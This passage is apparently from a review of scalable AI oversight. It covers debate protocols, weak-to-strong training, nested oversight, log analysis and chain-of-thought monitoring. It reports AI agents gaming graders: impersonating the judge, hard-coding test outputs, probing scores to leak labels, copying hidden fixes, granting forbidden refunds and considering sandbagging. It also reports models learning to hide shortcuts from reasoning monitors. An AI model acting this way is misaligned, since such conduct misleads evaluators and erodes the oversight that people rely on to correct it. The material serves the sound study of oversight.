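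Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but that nobody has publicly factored. A dishonest debater claims it has no prime factors, picks a number X, and argues that there is no factor below X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that at least one of these statements is false, but identifying which one would mean solving part of the factoring problem. So the honest debater can only insist that there is an error somewhere, and a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound proof. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is unusually hard, but the physics arguments had no similar feature to alert a judge.

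The judge can't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones are often long too. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two honest arguments, and each had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%.

Part of the trouble is that the 2018 theory allows the debaters unlimited computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater with realistic computing power can win, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. For software, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works.

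In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) kept the short debates but changed the opponent's job. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives each sub-claim a probability of being true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to pick a sub-claim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If neither can show a specific error, Bob wins.

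Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten sub-claims and knows that one is false, but not which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice has no better information about any single sub-claim, so on average she gains nothing by challenging him. If her claim were true and she could prove each part, she would challenge 90% as too low and win.

This protects the judge from arguments like the one about RSA-2048, but it also rejects some correct arguments. In the 30-step example, if Bob gives each step 97% instead of 99%, the chance that all of them hold falls from 74% to 40%. Alice may be unable to prove that his estimate for any one step is two points too low. The theorem's guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore applies only if she can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. In software, she might supply enough overlapping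 tests to show that the code probably works even if Bob has doubts about each test.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for fuzzy human judgements, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise beliefs. A July 2026 revision corrected a mistake in their original definition of stability that had undermined the main theorem. The corrected theorem still assumes that the judge gets the final small questions right.

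### Debates with real judges

Early experiments gave mixed results. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates did not help people answer questions about a text. Michael and others in 2023 and Khan and others in 2024 found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see. But Kenton and others found in 2024 that without hidden information, debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly. Some of the benefit in the hidden-text experiments probably came from debaters quoting useful passages.

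Carro, Mester and colleagues tested debates without hidden texts (*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026). They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for them in three short turns each. The judges included 507 people across five experiments. About half began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed.

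| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People judged more accurately after a debate, but not after hearing a single advocate. However, their accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing and reached only 57.6% after the debate. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which puts the margin of error on 57.6% at about 10 points, so the judges may have done no better than guessing even after the debate. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit extended to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but a rise of that size could easily be due to chance.

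The AI judges did not show the same weaknesses or gains as the people. GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though Claude's decline could be due to chance. Adding more AI judges did not significantly help, which fits the earlier evidence that AI judges make many of the same mistakes as each other.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate again beat consultancy. Human judges assessed 70.1% of disputed factual claims correctly after a debate. AI judges with human-like personas reached 78.5% when the debaters knew the personas. Controversial claims are closer to fuzzy work than programming puzzles are, because people come to them with strong opinions, but they still have factual answers, which a research strategy may not.

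*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate protects judges from rhetoric, as it should if the opponent can point the rhetoric out. Two AI debaters argued about detective stories, each accusing a different suspect, only one of whom was guilty. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to add jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing that might stick. Among 369 people, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not it was accusing the real culprit. A judge who would normally be right 60% of the time would be right about 69% of the time if the honest side used these tricks and 51% if the dishonest side did.

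The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only speeches that had swayed at least one of six AI models. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the tricks. But a model trained to win debates would search much harder for persuasive speeches than the researchers did.

### Training models to debate

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied what happens during such training. A model wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged them without seeing the correct answers. In the debate version, the stronger model also acted as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and if six votes favoured it, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

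Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all of the solver's answers contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The reward kept rising even as the judge's verdicts and the solver's answers became less accurate.

With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy didn't fall later in training. At its best, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when a program marked the answers during training. The lack of a later decline matters more than the small gain of two points, because on a fuzzy task the developer has no accuracy curve to show when to stop training.

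The critic also learned to object to ambiguous wording in problems, and in early runs without a word limit it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues fixed the length problem with limits of up to 150 words, but these also left less room to explain a subtle error. They think critics will exploit the judge unless something restricts them.

With a much weaker judge, the critic bluffed and invented quotations, and a rebuttal from the solver restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they did not train their critics to win. A rebuttal may be worth adding only once critics have learned to mislead.

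### Weak-to-strong training

In weak-to-strong training, a weak model labels a set of examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and a stronger model learns from those labels even though some are wrong. The strong model can outperform the weak one because it already has relevant knowledge, and the weak model's mistakes may be too irregular to learn. Burns and others introduced the idea in 2023 as an analogy for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

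Researchers report the result as the performance gap recovered:

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the weak teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6 of the gap. A student that copied all of the teacher's mistakes would recover none of it. The measure is unreliable when the gap is small. With a ceiling of 62%, a chance difference of one percentage point in the student's score would change the result by 0.5.

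In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was one with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods on chat preferences and recovered 0.23 of the gap at best. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. On the invented scale above, the researchers' result would put the student at 64.6% and the agents' result would put it at 79.4%.

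The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, and they exploited this in ways none of the researchers had expected. Some changed their prediction for a single test example and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. Others tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which worked and ignored the weak teacher.

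The 0.97 is therefore less informative than how the ideas performed in other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but not coding. A third, which had recovered 0.78 of the gap, improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only half a point in Anthropic's production training, a difference within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they did not get enough out of the model and that a better setup might still work.

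### Overseeing a much stronger model

Most of these experiments use one judge and one stronger model. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how well oversight works as the capability gap between the two grows. They had many pairs of models play games in which a "guard" tries to stop or catch a "Houdini", and related the win rates to each model's general Elo rating. They used the results to model nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks the next. Nested oversight works only if every step succeeds.

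The table shows estimated success rates when the strongest model is 400 Elo points above the first guard. With that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answer about ten times out of eleven.

| Game | The guard's task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden player who is eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
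| Wargames | Prevent an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses between two sides is right half of the time. In the debate game, stronger judges were more accurate and stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge, which is the pattern overseers would want. However, the models were prompted to play these roles, and the debaters could not cooperate against the judge. The estimates show that success depends heavily on the task, but they are less useful as forecasts for any real system.

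### Tests that need the answer in advance

All the accuracy figures above depend on an answer key. Elasky and colleagues had test cases, the detective stories had known culprits, and calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels for the ceiling. So researchers have tested scalable oversight mostly on checkable tasks, where it is least needed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it may be much harder for an AI judge to tell sound reasoning from plausible talk when there is no objective answer.

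Bowkis and colleagues suggest two kinds of stand-in for fuzzy research: work that a specialist can judge easily but a non-specialist can't, and finished research projects whose results came out after the model's training cutoff. Both would show whether an aid can bring a weak judge up to the level of current experts, but not whether it would catch mistakes those experts miss. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of their paper, training pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

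Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that debate can handle correlated evidence. Suppose five experiments that use the same flawed dataset all suggest that a model is safe. A judge may find each experiment convincing when it is debated separately, and could then count five pieces of evidence where there is really one. This mistake is easier to make when a question is split into parts, because the error is in how the parts fit together.

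The evidence on research itself is thin and not encouraging. In November, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) reported in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* that debate was little or no better than a single AI judge at spotting deliberately sabotaged research.

Proponents reply that the answer key is used only for measurement. Kenton and colleagues never showed it to the judge or used it in debate training, so a developer could apply the same method to work that has no key. Wen and colleagues argue that a general solution to weak-to-strong training would also work on problems that nobody can grade, and that choosing good measures is becoming the hard part of research. A follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, covers only failures that public benchmarks already measure.

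The reply shows that developers could use these methods on fuzzy tasks, but not that the methods would work there. Specialists differ widely about the prospects. In a public debate in August, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current institutions could not align AI systems far more capable than people, and Irving indicated strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*).

A more direct test would reuse the shadow evaluations. Non-specialists could read an agent's rejected paper and the human paper on the same question, then list the fatal flaws they found. Some would have the help of an AI critique or a debate, and others would have neither. Researchers would check the lists against the human authors' reviews. Including the human paper would show whether an aid persuaded readers to reject everything.

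## Reading transcripts and written reasoning

Critique and debate help a judge assess a finished answer. Evaluators can also read the log of an agent's commands, their results and any reasoning the model wrote along the way to see how the agent reached its answer. Two attempts can earn the same score, or even produce the same file, in very different ways.

Suppose the failing Helm test loads a file called `two-docs.yaml`, whose first document sets a port number to 80 and whose second sets it to 90. The test expects 90 because later values take precedence. The intended solution is to make Helm read all the documents in order. An agent could instead add a line that returns 90 whenever the file has that name. The test would pass, but a user whose file sets the port to 8000 and then to 9000 still couldn't use the feature.

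This is reward hacking, since the agent satisfied the grader without doing the task. A second test with different numbers would expose it. But if the agent copied the maintainers' own fix from the project's saved history, the code would be correct, so no test could expose the copying and only the log would show it.

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that how an agent passes a benchmark matters because evaluators use the result to predict how it will behave elsewhere. If an agent passes by copying a finished version of a feature, its score doesn't show whether it could build a new feature for a maintainer, who has no finished version for it to copy.

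A score can hide harmful behaviour too. On τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo score about the same. But in the logs of 13 questions with a pushy customer, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini to give in and grant something the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund or an upgrade.

### From thousands of logs to a few confirmed cases

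Reading logs by hand is slow. The shadow evaluations, for example, took a hundred hours. A small sample can also easily miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 2% of its runs, an evaluator who reads 50 random logs has a 64% chance of seeing at least one case. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 150 logs.

Evaluators therefore often use an AI model to search all the logs and then check what it finds. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the model flags 90% of these but also 5% of the honest runs. That makes 18 runs with cheating and 49 honest ones, so a person has to read 67 logs instead of 1,000. Without that check, the evaluator would report more than three times the true rate of cheating. The two missed cases are harder to find because they are among the 933 unflagged logs, and a person who read 100 of those would most likely find neither.

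Kirgis and colleagues recommend first deciding what the search is for. An evaluator who wants to know whether an agent ever deletes a database can tolerate false alarms, which a person can quickly dismiss, but needs to catch every case. Measuring how far cheating inflates a score requires keeping both kinds of error low. The evaluator then reads some logs, turns a vague question such as "did the agent cheat?" into precise conditions, and compares the AI reader's labels with human ones on logs that weren't used to write those conditions. Finally, the evaluator counts the behaviour separately among passes and failures, because cheating did little to raise the score if nearly all of it happened in attempts that failed anyway.

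The reader also needs the agent's full instructions, because whether a command counts as cheating can depend on the rules. For example, *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lets agents reuse public code but forbids recovering hidden answers.

Searching logs can also reveal faults in the test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found from its logs that an agent that comes with τ-Bench had real benchmark questions among its worked examples. Testing of the agent had already finished, and the results had to be dropped.

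### How often agents cheat

Reported rates depend heavily on which behavior is counted. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repair tasks, separates attempts, such as looking for solution files, from exploits, in which the agent adopts a strategy meant to pass the checks without making the intended repair. It also counts exploits that earned a reward separately. If 30 of 100 agents looked for solution files, 12 used an exploit and 6 of those earned a reward, an evaluator could truthfully report a rate of 30%, 12% or 6%. *OWE-Bench* counts attempts even if the agent later reversed them or the system blocked them, but it records false claims of success separately.

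Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, use a narrower definition in an audit of 3,810 passing runs. They call a pass "unearned" if the agent didn't solve the task, including cases where a weak test accepted incomplete work. An unearned pass counts as a violation only if the log also shows a specific trick, evidence that the agent chose it knowingly, and a link between the trick and the grade.

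Their process starts with a program that scans each log for warning signs, such as commands that open a project's history. An AI judge then labels the run, and a second judge challenges the label. If the two disagree, another model decides. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs themselves and agreed on 31, and the AI judges matched all 31 of those labels. That result is encouraging, but it covers only the runs that were clear enough for two people to agree on.

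The table gives the share of passed tasks on SWE-bench Pro in which Luo and colleagues found at least one violation.

| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Newest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 tasks | Claude Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Claude Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

Developers may have caused the final drop from 68% to zero by training the habit out of their models, or newer models may more often recognise a test and behave well in it. A model that writes down less of its reasoning also leaves less evidence that it acted knowingly, so some cases would no longer count as violations. But the log shows the command that opened a project's history even if the model writes down no reasoning, so missing evidence probably doesn't explain a drop that large.

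How often a model breaks the rules depends as much on the opportunities a task gives it as on the model itself. On Terminal-Bench, the same audit found violations in only 13% of the tasks GPT-5.6 Sol passed. Luo and colleagues also cite METR's 2025 finding that OpenAI's o3 model hacked the reward in 30.4% of its runs on the RE-Bench tasks and 0.7% on the HCAST tasks. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring code on RE-Bench.

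*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, so that one was always available, and measured how often agents took them. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of reward hacking, at 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, at 20.8%. A prompt that stressed the need for a valid solution lowered the rate by only about six percentage points. These figures measure how readily agents take a shortcut they come across, and would greatly overstate how often agents cheat on tasks that offer none.

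Removing the opportunity for reward hacking seems to work better than asking models not to do it. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the models' developer deleted the leaked project history from its benchmarks before testing, and that an AI judge and manual review then found no significant reward hacking.

### Correcting the scores

Suppose a model passes 80 of 100 tasks but uses a shortcut on 20 of those 80. If the evaluator counts those 20 as failures, the score falls to 60. But the model might have been able to solve some or all of them without the shortcut, so its true ability lies somewhere between 60 and 80.

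The audit by Luo and colleagues suggests that the lower figure can be much too low. Claude Fable 5 had violations on 36 of its 49 tasks. Its slightly newer successor, Fable 5.1, passed 24 of those 36 and had only four violations in all, so it solved at least 20 of them without any detected cheating. Fable 5 might have solved some of them honestly too.

To find out, evaluators have to close the leak and run the model again. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks and found that blocking the agent's original route sometimes left the same information available by another route. They now repeat the recorded exploit against each repaired task, run fresh attempts, and audit any new passes.

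Reading logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline. Nine had answer keys that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading faults. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks passed in all five attempts was 20.8%, and it rose to 40.0% without the faulty tasks. The models must have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks measured almost nothing. The researchers had treated a task that nearly every model failed as a possible sign of error when they developed their search, so the search is better at finding errors that lower scores than errors that raise them.

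### What written reasoning adds

Commands alone often leave an agent's purpose unclear. If the Helm agent opens the test file, it may be doing so to understand the requirement or to copy the expected number. Most current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they act. If that text includes a plan to return 90 for this file, there is little doubt about the purpose.

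Reasoning can also reveal thoughts that never affect the result. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 considered underperforming on a capability test but then answered honestly, so its score was the same as if it had never considered the idea. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, monitoring reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs.

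Written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needed it to reach its answer. If a model can't multiply two large numbers without writing down the intermediate steps, the text will contain the real calculation. But when a model can produce an answer without written steps, it can give any explanation, including one that omits what determined the answer. This makes reasoning better evidence about long, difficult plans than about simple ones, such as hard-coding the number 90.

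An incriminating passage is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean record. *OWE-Bench* accepts stated reasoning as support for a finding but never requires it, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes monitoring written reasoning as promising but imperfect, and warns that developers' training decisions could destroy the method.

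### Google's accidental penalty

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) gives an example of such damage. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid such a penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, open mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that are typical of reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

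Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start, and the number grew by the same 26% as those features.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

The total number of shortcuts grew, and the number that the reasoning didn't mention quadrupled, but an evaluator who counted suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. However, this is one small run, and the total number of shortcuts is an estimate based on features of the solutions.

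OpenAI had found the same effect in a deliberate experiment in 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that models under enough training pressure learned to write reasoning that hid their intent, and kept hacking.

Like Google, OpenAI graded the reasoning of several models by mistake, and its own investigation found no clear harm. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such mistakes can make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional. Later models may inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected models' reasoning.

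### Will reasoning remain useful?

Even if a developer never penalises a model's written reasoning, that reasoning may become less informative in future. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studied two abilities that would make a model harder to monitor: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what its written reasoning contains.

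The first ability improved along with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Researchers measure progress in this stage by perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Models with lower perplexity could do more without written reasoning, and some changes to a model's architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase the second ability. Wang and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

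They call both abilities imperfect proxies, since a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. But the trend will be hard to avoid, because improving text prediction is also one of the main ways developers make models more capable. In December, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence of the link and urged every frontier laboratory to publish its own figures. GPT-6 Astra could apparently already do half-hour tasks without written reasoning, and a programmer can think of faking a test in far less time than that.

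The evidence on whether models can control their reasoning is less settled. OpenAI reported in March that models were surprisingly bad at this and got worse with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. The November study found that reinforcement learning can have the opposite effect, so the result may depend on the kind of training. Evaluators read reasoning to reduce detection lag, but this method is subject to the same lag. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was very good at controlling its reasoning, but nobody knew when it came out because the benchmark for this ability didn't exist yet.

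UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* also examines how oversight could get worse as models become more capable.

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its output. In the earlier notation, where C is the reasoning and Y the output, this stage increases H(Y) − H(Y|C), the amount by which reading C reduces uncertainty about Y. It uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to fool one. The researchers deliberately made the reasoning of three test models less useful, and monitoring improved in all three after the extra training. But reasoning can predict an output perfectly without explaining it. Someone who reads "I will return 90" knows exactly what the Helm agent will do, but not whether it has solved the problem.

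### What logs can settle on fuzzy tasks

The methods so far mostly check passing results on tasks that already have a grader. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) assesses open-ended research from the log alone, without an answer key or a score. An AI model picks out excerpts containing the agent's claims, predictions and experiments, and a program checks that each excerpt appears in the log. Only the result of something the agent ran can support or refute a claim, no matter how confidently the agent writes.

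Most of the marks are simple fractions. In one run, 33 of 59 checks changed the status of something the agent had claimed or predicted, and the agent read and correctly interpreted the results of 30 of its 62 experiments. Its mark for experimental practice is the average of these two fractions, 0.52. Shi and colleagues compared the improvements that agents claimed with the logged results across 119 runs on 12 tasks, and found that only 16% to 29% were real.

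The scores also depend on how much a model writes down. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.08 for experimental practice, compared with 0.51 for GPT-5.5. Shi and colleagues explain that a model scores low on this measure if its log omits its reasoning, so the gap may have little to do with how well the two models experiment.

Some research habits may help predict success. On nine of ten tasks, the best run tried more new ideas in its second half than the worst run did. If the habit made no difference, luck would produce a result at least this strong about 1% of the time. However, Shi and colleagues examined several habits, which makes it more likely that one would fit by chance.

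For fuzzy work, logs are most useful for catching fabrication and skipped steps. They can show whether an agent opened the sources it cites in an essay, ran the experiment in its report, or tried the Helm feature before documenting it. An expert who read only the finished work might need days to find the same problems.

But an agent can read every source and still write a dull essay, or carefully test a question that isn't worth asking. In Welleck's test of follow-up research, 21 of the agents' papers passed the integrity check, but none of them met the scientists' conditions for an acceptable paper.
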